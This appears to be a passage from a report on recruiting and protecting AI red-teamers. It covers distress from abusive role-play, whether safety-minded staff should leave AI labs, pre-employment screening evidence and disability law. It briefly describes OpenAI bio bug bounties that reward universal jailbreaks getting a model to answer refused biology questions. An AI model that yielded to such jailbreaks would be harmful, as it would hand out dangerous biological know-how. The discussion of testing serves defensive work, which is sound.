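A company that hires many red-teamers could separate the effects of selection from those of exposure by randomizing twice. It would first copy the Zambian design, running a career advert in randomly chosen regions and a mission advert in the rest, and telling everyone hired the same things about the job. Before any work began, all applicants would answer questions about their mental health, past trauma and reactions to disturbing text. Independent researchers would keep the answers from the recruiters, because applicants would hide problems they expected to count against them.

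Next, a lottery would decide what each recruit did for the first eight weeks. Half would do abusive role-play, and half would spend the same hours, for the same pay, on tests without disturbing content, such as tricking a model into revealing a password. The researchers would interview everyone again afterwards, including those who had quit. The company would have to exempt these interviews from its non-disclosure agreements.

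The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Advert | Distressed on arrival | After eight weeks of neutral tests | After eight weeks of abusive role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| Mission | 16% | 16% | 34% |

The mission advert attracted more people who were already distressed, which is a selection effect. Role-play added 8 percentage points of distress among the career recruits and 18 among the mission recruits. These increases are exposure effects, and the 10-point difference shows that the mission advert also attracted people whom the work was more likely to harm. If role-play had added 8 points in both groups, the mission recruits would have been more distressed from the start but no more vulnerable to the work. The neutral group is necessary because people's moods also change for reasons unrelated to the content, such as the strain of starting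 a new job.

With these figures, about 280 recruits would give an 80% chance of detecting the average harm from role-play. Anthropic had more workers than that in 2022. Detecting the 10-point difference between the adverts would take about 1,900 recruits, so several companies would probably have to pool their results. Scoring distress on a continuous scale would reduce the numbers needed, because a yes-or-no measure ignores how much worse a person feels.

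The same experiment could test whether playing the aggressor is especially harmful by adding a third group that reads the role-players' conversations. The readers and role-players would see the same words, but only the role-players would have invented them.

The design compares the recruits from two adverts with each other. To find out whether either group is more vulnerable than the population it came from, the researchers would also need people who were not recruited through an advert. They could pick software engineers at random and offer enough money that nearly all of them took part, but paying people so much to accept a psychological risk would be hard to justify.

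The best justification for randomly assigning people to distressing work is that the company would have given the work to someone anyway. Recruits would have to know about the random assignment before they accepted the job, and be free to switch to neutral tests without losing pay. The groups could swap after eight weeks to share the burden, but researchers would then lose the comparison they need to detect harm that appears months later.

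An ethics committee would probably also insist on excluding applicants with a serious recent illness. This would protect them but remove some of the most vulnerable people from the experiment. If the mission advert attracted more of those people, the experiment would underestimate how much more likely that advert's recruits were to be harmed.

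## Does warning conscientious people away make risky work riskier?

Most of the evidence so far concerns risks to the recruits themselves. But work on advanced AI could also harm other people, which makes careless recruits unsuited to it. Some people who fear that harm urge anyone with a conscience to avoid the companies building the most capable models. If only conscientious people listen, the warning could leave the work to those who care least about harming others.

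### The argument and its conditions

The forum post *Devil's Advocate* argues that warning conscientious people away from risky work can make it riskier. It replies to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had asked people to stop advancing AI capabilities. The post grants that the field is dangerous and that thoughtful people will heed a warning to stay out. If few others can do the work, progress slows, and it may stop if too few remain. But if the field already has enough contributors to keep growing, the warning mainly changes who they are, leaving a group that is less thoughtful and conscientious on average.

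The author believes AI has passed that point, and therefore encourages thoughtful people to join the strongest teams at companies like OpenAI, Google and Meta. As in Akerlof's used-car market, the best withdraw first, here because careful people take the warning most seriously.

### A staff of 100

Suppose 30 of a company's 100 employees are cautious. A public warning persuades 15 of the cautious employees to leave, and the company replaces them from a pool in which only 10% of people are cautious. On average, 1.5 of the replacements are cautious, so the cautious share of the staff falls from 30% to 16.5%.

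If the company cannot replace the employees who leave, 15 of the remaining 85 (17.6%) are cautious, which is hardly better, but the company now does less work. To see how this affects safety, suppose a cautious employee makes one dangerous mistake a year and any other employee makes two.

| | Staff | Cautious share | Mistakes a year | Mistakes per 100 years of staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 100 | 30% | 170 | 170 |
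| Half the cautious leave, and the company replaces them | 100 | 16.5% | 183.5 | 183.5 |
| Half the cautious leave, and the company cannot replace them | 85 | 17.6% | 155 | 182 |

The warning raises the number of mistakes by 8% if the company replaces all 15 people, but cuts it by 9% if the company replaces none of them. Mistakes become more frequent than they would be without the warning once the company has replaced eight.

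Even the slower company makes more mistakes per unit of work. If it finishes the same model, a year's work takes about 14 months and includes 182 mistakes instead of 170. Whether that is an improvement depends on what others do with the extra two months. Regulators or outside researchers might use them to prepare, or a competitor might use them to catch up.

The table also treats cautious people only as careful workers, but *Devil's Advocate* says they should also be "a voice of reason in the room". Suppose the company picks five employees at random to review each launch. The warning lowers the chance that at least one is cautious from 84% to about 60% if the company replaces the people who stay away, or 63% if it doesn't. This matters only if one cautious reviewer can change the decision.

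### Can a cautious employee change anything?

According to one reply to *Devil's Advocate*, discouraging thoughtful people from applying does not make the work riskier. The reply's reasoning is that thoughtfulness makes people more willing not to build AI at all, but no better at making it safe, and that nobody can act on that willingness while keeping a job whose purpose is to build AI.

The reply is too sweeping. An engineer can report a failed test or argue for a delay without refusing to build anything. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests, although the report doesn't establish whether less cautious employees would have made a different decision. The reply is more convincing when applied to someone who wants to stop the whole project, because no company is likely to give an employee that power.

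The value of a cautious employee also depends on the company's prospects, a point made in the discussion of *Devil's Advocate*. If the company will fail however carefully its staff work, their time is better spent elsewhere. If it has a good chance of success, small improvements could matter a lot. People therefore disagree about where to work partly because they disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe, and evidence about recruitment would not resolve that disagreement.

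### The calls to leave in 2026

The argument became much less hypothetical in the autumn of 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) quotes his statement that neither company was acting responsibly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he also called on other staff to rethink their work.

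David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, left OpenAI soon afterwards. He argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He objected to the company's method of releasing systems, looking for problems and then fixing them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

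These two departures fit different rows of the staffing table. Coxon worked directly on making models more capable, so losing him might slow that work slightly until the company found someone equally good. Losing the person who writes the safety reports might not slow development at all, and his successor might write less candid ones.

On 8 October, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) addressed safety-minded staff in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He conceded that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but argued that safety efforts inside the companies were not slowing the race enough because they sometimes conflict with shipping the next model. He also rejected the claim that each company must win the race before a less responsible rival does.

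Bengio responds to the staffing problem by arguing that the leavers would do something useful elsewhere. He founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and wrote that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to the work. He said it lacked time and "people like you". This is a mission appeal from someone with jobs to fill, though that does not make his reasons wrong. The staffing example leaves out whatever good the 15 leavers do in their next jobs, which could outweigh the extra mistakes at their old company.

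Benton (2026) describes a move of this kind in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. He was going to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, because he doubted that politicians would act while only the companies could see what their most advanced systems were doing. He wrote that many of his former colleagues felt trapped, because "less conscientious people" would replace them if they stopped, and they might take part in enormous harm if they continued.

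### Reasons to stay

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and used to manage Benton, agrees with those who left about the danger. After Coxon resigned, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also said Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He had earlier called most current models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), and explained why he still worried about later ones. Someone with those views could reasonably think the work is going well enough to continue and is too important to abandon.

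The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained his reasons for joining Anthropic much more fully in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He too thought there was a double-digit chance that the technology would destroy humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. But he also thought AI companies were unusually well placed to help in some ways, such as by sharing credible evidence of danger, setting an example in testing and supporting regulation. On balance he judged the world better off with Anthropic than without it, though he was less sure than he wanted to be.

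Carlsmith did not think his decision depended on that judgment. A person can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall, just as a cautious employee in the staffing example prevents mistakes at a company that still makes 170 a year. He also wrote that the only viable justification for building superintelligence now is that somebody else might build it anyway. This is the replacement argument applied to companies instead of employees, and it has the same weakness, which is that if every company relies on it, they all keep building something that none of them thinks is safe.

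At least some people can stay in their jobs and speak out. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Ishual and Bagiński urge staff who consider the race unacceptable to say so publicly. Hubinger, a senior researcher, has said something close to this and kept his job, but a junior researcher might hesitate to risk hers.

### Should a careers charity list these jobs?

80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers, runs a job board that has included roles at AI companies. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon (2024) argued that the board should not send people to OpenAI because the company had been too manipulative and reckless and had done too little to prevent catastrophe. Raemon thought the board should also remove Anthropic's jobs, but found that case less clear.

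The manager of the board replied that listing a job does not endorse the employer, and that some roles offer a chance to do good work even at organisations whose mission he disagrees with. By then 80,000 Hours had restricted its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. Some critics still objected that the safety jobs were mostly for show, and others complained that the board called its jobs "handpicked" without warning applicants about the companies' past behaviour. *Devil's Advocate* implies that such a warning would deter the applicants the critics would most like to see in those jobs.

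The size of the effect depends on how much of a company's recruitment goes through the job board. In the staffing example, suppose the listings raise the cautious share of new recruits from 10% to 20%. With 15 vacancies, that adds 1.5 cautious people and brings the cautious share of the staff to 18% instead of 16.5%. Making up for one wave of resignations through the listings would take several years of hiring.

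Safety jobs may also help a company recruit for its other roles. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* argues that looking serious about safety attracts idealistic researchers, who then work on making models more capable. If so, public resignations could make all of a company's vacancies harder to fill, which would bring it closer to the bottom row of the table. But high pay will attract applicants whatever they think of the company. In 2026, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed a job modelling catastrophic risks at OpenAI with a salary of $325,000.

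### Does staying change people?

The case for staying assumes that cautious people remain cautious. Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, calls people who expect to influence an AI company deluded and urges them to quit despite the money and prestige. *Why I think it's net harmful* describes a more ordinary mechanism, in which working long hours with people on the same payroll makes it hard to keep an independent view of safety.

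This would be an exposure effect, and even a moderate one could matter. If a fifth of the remaining cautious employees stopped being cautious each year, and no new ones arrived, the original 30 would fall to about 15 in three years. Staying would then have reduced the number of cautious employees as much as the walkout did.

Carlsmith planned for this danger. He had published his main views before he joined Anthropic, intended to keep talking to people who disagreed with the company, and tried to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave. He and Anthropic also agreed that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there. These precautions seem sensible, but he had to judge for himself whether they were working, and people have trouble noticing gradual shifts in their own views.

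Individual cases support both answers. Robinson left OpenAI as a critic after three and a half years, and Coxon gave up equity to leave, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Neither had lost his independence. However, people who gradually stopped worrying have no reason to announce it, so they are missing from the public record. Coxon described the colleagues who stayed as almost resigned to the race, and said they kept their heads down and tried to make their own work safe. Bengio admits that he once believed whatever allowed him to continue the research he loved. He was a university professor for most of that time, so leaving a company may not be enough to escape this kind of reasoning.

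### Who leaves, and who replaces them?

OpenAI has lost many of its safety leaders. The Next Web reports that the company dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 and disbanded the successor, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four more departures around that summer, including those of the heads of ethics and safety systems.

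A list of names doesn't give the rate of departures, though, or show how many people left other departments. Former employee Daniel Kokotajlo estimated in 2024 that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the long-term safety of very advanced AI had left. He told Fortune (2024) that he could not speak for all of them, but suspected that they shared his view that the company was not ready for what it was building. Other departures had different causes. Bot Mutiny mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak, and a reorganisation can push out people who wanted to stay.

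Some people who leave a company also stay in the industry. In May 2024, Fortune (2024) described Anthropic as the main beneficiary of safety-minded people's dissatisfaction with OpenAI, whose former Superalignment co-leader Jan Leike had just moved there. Suppose two companies each have 30 cautious people among 100 staff, and 15 cautious people at one swap places with 15 less cautious people at the other. The industry's average level of caution is unchanged, but one company now has 45 cautious staff and the other has 15. If a single careless company can cause a disaster, this sorting makes everyone less safe even though nobody has left the field. Carlsmith worried about the company that attracts cautious people, fearing that too much of the safety community's talent would gather at Anthropic and that the community's members would start to think alike.

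The largest gap in the evidence concerns the replacements. The 10% in the staffing example is an assumption, and no company appears to have published data that would give a real figure. Personality surveys do not fill this gap. In 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed AI safety researchers and included questions about personality, but a survey of people in the field cannot show how they differ from those who left it or heeded a warning never to join. Personality questionnaires also use "conscientiousness" to mean being organised, diligent and dependable, so someone could score highly while working hard on a system she ought to have refused to build.

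## Can tests and interviews identify unsuitable volunteers?

Recruiters can screen applicants before hiring them, even if they can't control who answers an advert. But even if a test is fairly accurate, most of the people it rejects would have done the work unharmed.

### Testing 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a red team, and the work would seriously harm 100 of them, a base rate of 10%. The recruiter's questionnaire has a sensitivity of 70%, meaning it flags 70% of those 100 people. Its specificity is 80%, meaning it passes 80% of the other 900.

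| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 180 | 250 |
| Passed | 30 | 720 | 750 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The test classifies 79% of the applicants correctly, but only 28% of those it flags are at risk. False alarms outnumber correct flags because nine times as many applicants are safe as are at risk. A lower base rate makes the problem worse. If only 20 of the 1,000 applicants were at risk, the same test would flag 210 people, and only 14 of them (7%) would be at risk.

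The test still helps, because 4% of those who pass are at serious risk, compared with 10% of all applicants. A recruiter who hired 50 people at random from those who passed would, on average, hire two people at serious risk instead of five.

These figures assume honest answers, but applicants who want the job have a reason to hide their symptoms. If half of the 70 people the test would have caught hide theirs, it catches only 35, and the share at risk among those who pass is 65 out of 785, or 8.3%. A recruiter who hires 50 of those who pass then takes on about four people at serious risk, compared with five without the test, and still turns away 180 applicants who would have been fine.

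A good clinician could clear many of those 180 in a follow-up interview. But if the recruiter interviewed only people the questionnaire had flagged, the clinician would never meet those who hid their symptoms. Self-reports can be unreliable even when the employer could check them. According to *Low validity of self-report in identifying recent mental health diagnosis*, a questionnaire that American troops completed before going to Afghanistan in 2007 was poor at detecting recent diagnoses.

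### Screening in the emergency services

Real tests may be less accurate than the one in this example. *Pre-incident Training to Build Resilience in First Responders* (Wild and Greenberg, 2020) found no evidence that screening emergency workers before they start the job is effective.

*The usefulness of pre-employment and pre-deployment psychological screening for disaster relief workers* (Opie, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 62 studies covering 41 possible predictors of later distress or illness. It rated only three as reliable: a history of mental illness, earlier stressful events such as a bereavement, and being a volunteer rather than a professional. Of 11 studies that examined past mental illness and PTSD, ten found a link.

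However, 60 of the 62 studies questioned people only after the disaster, so they relied on memories that illness may have distorted. The volunteers may also have done worse because they had less training or support. Opie and colleagues concluded that employers should not yet use such screening for disaster workers, because it could exclude skilled people and encourage discrimination.

There is even less evidence about people who look at disturbing material for a living. Brooks, Guruswamy and Greenberg (2026), in *Effectiveness of psychological interventions for remote workplace trauma*, searched for studies of such workers, including police who investigate child abuse images. They found 28 studies of protective measures, but none tested the effectiveness of psychological screening before the job. They correctly report that screening has no demonstrated benefit, but nobody has shown that it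 fails in this kind of work either.

Tehrani and Hesketh (2019) are more optimistic. In *The role of psychological screening for emergency service responders*, they argue that the evidence supports both screening and surveillance (repeated checks on people already in the job) for emergency roles with high exposure to trauma. The disagreement is partly about the purpose of the checks. Repeated checks can find people who have become ill and need help, which is easier than predicting who will become ill before they start the job.

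Some tests may identify unsuitable volunteers better than questionnaires about their past. In studies that followed emergency workers from before they started the job, the evidence was stronger for reactions to simulated trauma and for habits such as harsh self-criticism than for past diagnoses. It was still too weak for employers to base hiring decisions on it.

### British troops and American brigades

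Armies have tried screening on a much larger scale. In the Second World War, the United States identified about two million men as likely to break down in combat, according to Opie and colleagues. Yet psychiatric breakdowns in the field were at least as common as in the First World War. The army stopped the programme after General George Marshall became alarmed at how many men it was losing. Men who enlisted after psychiatrists had rejected them failed more often than others, but nearly all served satisfactorily.

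Rona, Hooper and colleagues (2006) described that history in *Mental health screening in armed forces before the Iraq war* and tested whether modern questionnaires would do better. In 2002, before planning for the war began, they gave questionnaires to a random sample of the British armed forces. Two to three years later, 1,885 of them answered again.

The PTSD questionnaire had a specificity of 98% but a sensitivity of only 24%. It flagged 45 people in 2002, and about 12 of them met its criteria for PTSD at the second survey, as did 39 people it had not flagged. Excluding everyone it flagged would therefore have reduced the rate of PTSD only from 2.7% to 2.1%. A shortened version flagged 13 of the 669 people who went to Iraq. One of those 13 had PTSD afterwards, as did 13 people it had not flagged.

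Rona and colleagues caution that screening might become worthwhile if PTSD were more common. It is more common among content moderators, about 26% of whom had probable PTSD in a recent survey. If the British questionnaire were equally accurate for them, about four-fifths of the people it flagged would be true cases. But about 21% of those who passed would also be cases, because most people who later became ill would have had no symptoms to report beforehand.

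A questionnaire about general distress caught more of the later cases (42%), but it flagged a fifth of the troops, and most of those it flagged were not distressed at the second survey. These results may also overstate how well the questionnaires would work in real screening, because the researchers promised confidentiality. Soldiers might have answered differently if they knew that an answer could keep them at home or get them sent home. On the other hand, the armed forces had already selected these people, so a test might find more problems among red team applicants who had never been screened.

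An American study had much more encouraging results. Warner and colleagues' *Effectiveness of Mental Health Screening and Coordination of In-Theater Care* (2011) compared three army brigades that had mental health screening before going to Iraq in 2007 with three that did not. A doctor or other primary care provider questioned every soldier in the screened brigades about diagnoses, treatment and medication. Mental health staff then saw 819 of the 10,678 soldiers. They held back or delayed only 74, and arranged care in Iraq for others who needed it.

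| Problem in the first six months | Screened brigades | Unscreened brigades |
|---|---|---|
| Sought care for combat stress | 15.7% | 22.0% |
| Sought care for a psychiatric disorder | 2.9% | 13.2% |
| Sought care for suicidal thoughts | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Had their duties restricted | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Left Iraq by air for mental health reasons | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Excluding vulnerable soldiers cannot explain most of this difference. At the unscreened brigades' rate, about 1,100 more soldiers in the screened brigades would have sought care for psychiatric disorders, but the army had held back or delayed only 74. The follow-up care is a more plausible explanation. For example, 96 soldiers whose medication would normally have ruled them out went to Iraq with special permission. Staff saw each of them at least once a month, and all 96 completed their deployment.

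Even the follow-up care may not explain the whole difference, because 1,100 is more than the 819 soldiers the mental health staff assessed. Some soldiers may have sought care several times and been counted each time. The assignment of brigades was not random, so they may also have differed in other ways. Each brigade's own mental health team recorded the outcomes. The comparison covered only six months, so it cannot show whether the benefit lasted.

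The British and American results are compatible because they concern different uses of screening. Rona and colleagues tested whether symptoms could predict who would be ill years later. Warner and colleagues tested a programme that looked for existing illness and treated it. Such a programme works only if the treatment helps, but it does not depend on predicting who will become ill later.

A red team could copy the American programme more cheaply than it could build a better predictor. In the example of 1,000 applicants, a recruiter who rejects everyone flagged wrongly turns away 180 people. Offering flagged recruits a monthly appointment instead would mean that these mistakes led only to some unnecessary appointments. Applicants would also have less reason to hide their symptoms, provided they believed that they would not be rejected for answering honestly.

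### Screening for danger to others

Malicious applicants are much rarer than vulnerable ones, which makes them harder to identify. Suppose one applicant in 10,000 wants to use a pathogen as a weapon. A test that always caught that person and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag about 100 harmless people for every attacker. Laboratories might accept that ratio because one attacker could kill many people, but they would need a fair way to investigate everyone flagged.

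In the United States, the FBI checks criminal and other records before anyone can work with the most tightly regulated pathogens and toxins. The army's personnel reliability programme goes further, combining a background investigation with medical evaluation, drug testing and continuing observation by supervisors.

The case of Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax at an army laboratory in Maryland, has strongly influenced the debate about such programmes. In 2008 he killed himself as prosecutors prepared to charge him over the anthrax letters that had killed five people in 2001. The Justice Department concluded that he had sent them, but he never stood trial, and a National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

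A panel of behavioural experts reviewed Ivins's psychiatric records and reported in 2011 that his history should have disqualified him from the security clearance he needed. The information was in his medical records, but nobody had followed it up. Collecting such information is useless if nobody reads it, and a single check at hiring is not enough for someone who will have access to pathogens for decades.

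It is less clear that laboratories should exclude people with a psychiatric history. The Ivins case concerns one man whom the checks missed, so it does not show how many harmless scientists a stricter rule would exclude. Such a rule could also discourage scientists from seeking treatment. In 2009, a federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended against a national reliability programme, partly because there was little evidence that such measures prevented misuse by insiders. But in 2012 the government decided to require laboratories that handle the most dangerous agents to assess people's suitability before giving them access and to monitor them afterwards.

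AI companies ask much less of outside testers, at least publicly. Applicants to OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2025) had to give their name, affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan, and sign a non-disclosure agreement if accepted. OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) had the same requirements a month later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered a top prize of $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single prompt that would get the model to answer five biological questions it should refuse. OpenAI invited people from "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" and reviewed new applications, but did not explain how it vetted anyone.

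In July 2026 OpenAI turned its bio bug bounty into a continuing private programme and doubled the top prize. *Bio Bug Bounty* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a short application that asks for a name, affiliation and experience. It mentions no background or health check, though OpenAI may make further checks in private.

Light vetting is easier to defend here than in a laboratory, because contestants attack a model with its safeguards on, and a malicious person with a ChatGPT account could try similar attacks without applying. Strict checks are much easier to justify when a company gives testers a model without safeguards or shows them correct answers to dangerous questions. A non-disclosure agreement gives little protection against someone who is planning a serious crime.

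### What may a recruiter ask?

In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act generally forbids employers from requiring medical examinations or asking questions likely to reveal a disability, including questions about mental health, until they have made a conditional job offer. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the law, and its *Enforcement Guidance* (1995) classifies a psychological test as medical if its results could help identify a mental disorder, but not if it measures only honesty or tastes.

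An American employer may ask all applicants to demonstrate the work before making an offer, so a red team could give them a sample task. Measuring their heart rates during the task would make it a medical examination, which has to wait until after the offer. Reactions to simulated trauma are among the more promising predictors of later illness, so the employer may have to delay some of the best tests until then.

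After an offer, the employer can ask about mental health if it asks everyone entering the same type of job and keeps the answers confidential. It can withdraw the offer on safety grounds because of a disability only if it establishes a "direct threat", meaning a significant risk of substantial harm that reasonable adjustments cannot reduce enough. The harm can be to the worker herself, a rule the Supreme Court upheld in *Chevron v. Echazabal* (2002), where an oil company had kept a man with a liver condition out of a refinery job. But the test in the example is wrong for 72% of the people it flags, so a positive result would be weak evidence of a direct threat.

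Britain has a similar rule in section 60 of the *Equality Act 2010*. A recruiter must not ask about an applicant's health until it has offered her work, conditionally or not, or added her to a pool from which it will choose people later. One exception allows questions needed to establish whether she can carry out a function intrinsic to the work, after any reasonable adjustments. Asking whether she can read violent text for four hours a day with breaks would fit this exception better than asking whether she has ever had PTSD.

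The section also exempts vetting for national security, which could apply to some government testers. Only the equality regulator can take action against a recruiter just for asking a forbidden question. But a rejected applicant can sue for discrimination if she thinks the recruiter acted on her answer, and a tribunal can treat the question as evidence in her favour.

The American rules on hiring usually do not cover unpaid volunteers, according to the Job Accommodation Network, an advice service on disability at work. A volunteer may count as an employee if she receives significant pay or benefits, or if the volunteering usually leads to a job. A contest that offers interviews to its top ten performers probably does not meet the second condition for most entrants.

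American contractors are also outside the employment rules if they are genuinely in business for themselves. Demaya and Demaya (2026) explain in *Disability Rights and Non-Traditional Workers* that this depends on their working conditions, not on what the contract calls them. A red-teamer who relies on one company for supervision, tools and income might count as its employee. If an agency places her there, both the agency and the company can be liable for discrimination. Other disability laws may protect volunteers as participants in a programme, especially one with federal funding.

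In Britain, a disabled woman who volunteered as an adviser at a Citizens Advice Bureau tried to sue over being asked to leave. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that she could not, because she had no employment contract (New Law Journal's *DDA 1995 exception* (2012)). The court also found that European equality law did not protect her (UK Human Rights Blog's *Volunteers not entitled to protection of disability discrimination laws* (2012)).

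Paid "volunteers" may be in a stronger position. Stevens & Bolton's *Volunteer or worker?* (2026) reports a Court of Appeal decision that volunteer coastguards could be workers during the activities for which they could claim payment. The case concerned general employment rights, not health questions, but it suggests that calling a paid red-teamer a volunteer would not determine whether she is legally a worker. Section 60 expressly covers contract work, so British recruiters cannot avoid it simply by hiring through an agency.

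### Would screening exclude the best testers?

A screening test may first exclude people whose experience makes them useful testers. A survivor of abuse who answers honestly may report past treatment, nightmares or a diagnosis. If the company rejects her, she misses out on a job because of what someone else did to her, and the company loses an able tester.

Rejecting everyone like her would also be a poor way to prevent harm. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 applicants have lived experience, and the work would seriously harm 45 of them, or 30%. The other 55 people at risk are among the remaining 850 applicants, or about 6% of that group. Even with this large a difference, rejecting all 150 would turn away 105 people whom the work would not seriously harm, and more than half of the people at risk would still be among the remaining applicants.

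The real difference may be smaller. In the review by Opie and colleagues, none of the three studies of earlier trauma similar to the disaster work found a link with later PTSD. People who had coped with a similar event may have known what to expect, or the people most affected by one may have avoided the work. But disaster relief differs from role-playing one's own abuser, and the evidence on past trauma in general was mixed.

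Opie and colleagues recommend careful individual assessment and monitoring for people with a history of mental illness, rather than automatic rejection. For a red team, this could mean asking a clinician to discuss the actual tasks with a volunteer who has survived abuse. She might be able to test a model's advice to victims, or help design attacks that someone else carries out, without playing an abuser.

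Individual assessment is expensive, and clinicians make mistakes. These are fair objections to assessing thousands of contest entrants, but they are weaker when a team is about to give 20 people a month of violent role-play. The decision is harder when a clinician judges a survivor to be at high risk, but she understands the danger and still wants the job. Her skill is not a good enough reason to hire her, because the company would gain from it while she bore most of the harm. Respect for her choice is a better reason, though it is weaker if she needs the money or could not easily leave.

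No published study appears to have followed red-teamers with lived experience, so a clinician assessing such a volunteer would have to rely mostly on evidence from other occupations.

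## Can the offer be designed so that unsuitable people decline?

A recruiter who cannot reliably detect vulnerable applicants can try to design the offer so that those applicants decline it. This removes both the need to disclose a diagnosis and the incentive to hide one. But applicants have to learn what the work is like before they commit, and those who misjudge it need to be able to leave.

### Describing the work honestly

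A realistic job preview tells applicants about the bad parts of a job as well as the good. The psychologist John Wanous, who coined the term in 1973, later proposed four ways previews could reduce quitting. One is self-screening, in which unsuited applicants decline the job. The other three apply to people who join, who might be less disappointed, better prepared for the stress, and more inclined to trust an employer that had been honest with them.

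Previews reduce quitting only slightly. Phillips combined 40 studies in *Effects of realistic job previews on multiple organizational outcomes* (1998), and Earnest, Allen and Landis published a newer meta-analysis in 2011. Solove's *Too Legit to Quit?* (2015) reports that they estimated the correlation between previews and voluntary quitting at −0.06 and −0.07 respectively, and between previews and all departures, including dismissals, at −0.05 and −0.04. If 30% of a workforce quits and half the workforce saw a preview, a correlation of −0.07 means that about 27% of those who saw one quit, compared with 33% of the rest. Solove's own study of call-centre staff found no significant effect.

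It is doubtful that even this small effect comes from unsuited people declining. Phillips found that applicants who saw a preview were less likely to drop out of recruitment, although Solove reports that Earnest and colleagues found more self-selection. Earnest and colleagues also found, contrary to Phillips, that previews worked slightly better after hiring, when it was too late to decline the offer. In an experiment with bank tellers, a preview from a serving teller reduced early departures and a brochure did not, but the experiment found no sign that self-selection explained the difference. Black (1988), in *The Effects of Realistic Job Previews on Turnover*, reports that 18% of applicants for clerks' jobs at a defence plant dropped out after a preview, but some of them would probably have dropped out anyway.

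Nurses face more distress at work than bank tellers do. In *An Exploratory Investigation into Theoretical Mechanisms Underlying Realistic Job Previews*, 8.5% of nurses who received a preview quit, compared with 17.8% of those who received none, though the evidence for a difference was weak by the usual statistical standard. The results suggested that the preview worked by bringing nurses' expectations closer to reality, which helped them cope and made the employer seem more caring.

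Quitting is also a poor measure of harm, because a tester who quits a job that is making her ill has protected herself. Wanous expected previews to strengthen commitment, because people would feel they had chosen the job knowingly. A tester who had received a clear warning might therefore stay too long, thinking she had no right to complain.

*Realistic Job Previews*, a test of whether warnings drive away the best applicants, found that people gave fairly heavy weight to negative information about a job. But a vivid warning could also attract people who like danger. The words "of prison life" seem to have put off most students and left a more aggressive group, and police postcards that stressed the challenge of the job tripled applications. A warning such as "Only the toughest can handle what our testers see" is also a dare. A plain statement that testers spend ten hours a week writing as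 an abuser, and that some have slept badly afterwards, is probably less enticing. A recruiter could test this by randomising which version people see.

Even a plain warning might not deter the abuse survivor, because a more precise description of the abuse also shows her more clearly what she wants to prevent. The warning would at least let her make an informed choice. However, QIC-WD's *Realistic Job Previews*, a research summary for child welfare agencies, notes that previews make an employer seem more honest but less attractive, and advises caution where applicants are already scarce.

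### What the pay tells applicants

Applicants also take the pay as a sign of how risky the work is. *Informative inducement* (Cryder, London and colleagues, 2010) reports three experiments on people's interest in potentially risky research studies. Higher payments made people more willing to take part, but also made them think the studies were riskier and spend longer reading about the risks. *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* cites this result to argue that large payments do not make people overlook danger.

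Hoffart and Scheibehenne (2019), in *Pill or bill?*, asked 483 people to imagine a trial of an Ebola vaccine. Those who read that it paid $10,000 expected 237 of every 1,000 participants to have side effects, while those who read that it paid $500 expected 170. These averages exclude the most extreme fifth of the answers, as the researchers had planned in advance. With every answer included, there was no longer evidence of a difference, perhaps because some people had typed 0 or 1,000 without thinking.

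The extra caution may also depend on having time to think. In another experiment, people spent 38 seconds on the risk information when offered nothing and 304 seconds when offered £1,000. When the researchers kept their minds busy with something else, the offer instead cut the time from 133 seconds to 49. A high offer might therefore make applicants less careful, rather than more, if they are busy or under pressure.

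Pay is an unreliable guide to risk. One participant in *Picking and Choosing Among Phase I Trials* said, "The more they pay you, presumably the riskier it is." But drug trials are supposed to pay for time and inconvenience, so a long, safe trial can pay well and look dangerous. However, about a third of the research institutes in a survey cited by *When money talks* said they considered the expected risk when setting pay. A red team could remove the ambiguity by stating how much of the fee is for the hazard. When Cryder and colleagues made the link between payment and risk explicit, people responded to it more strongly.

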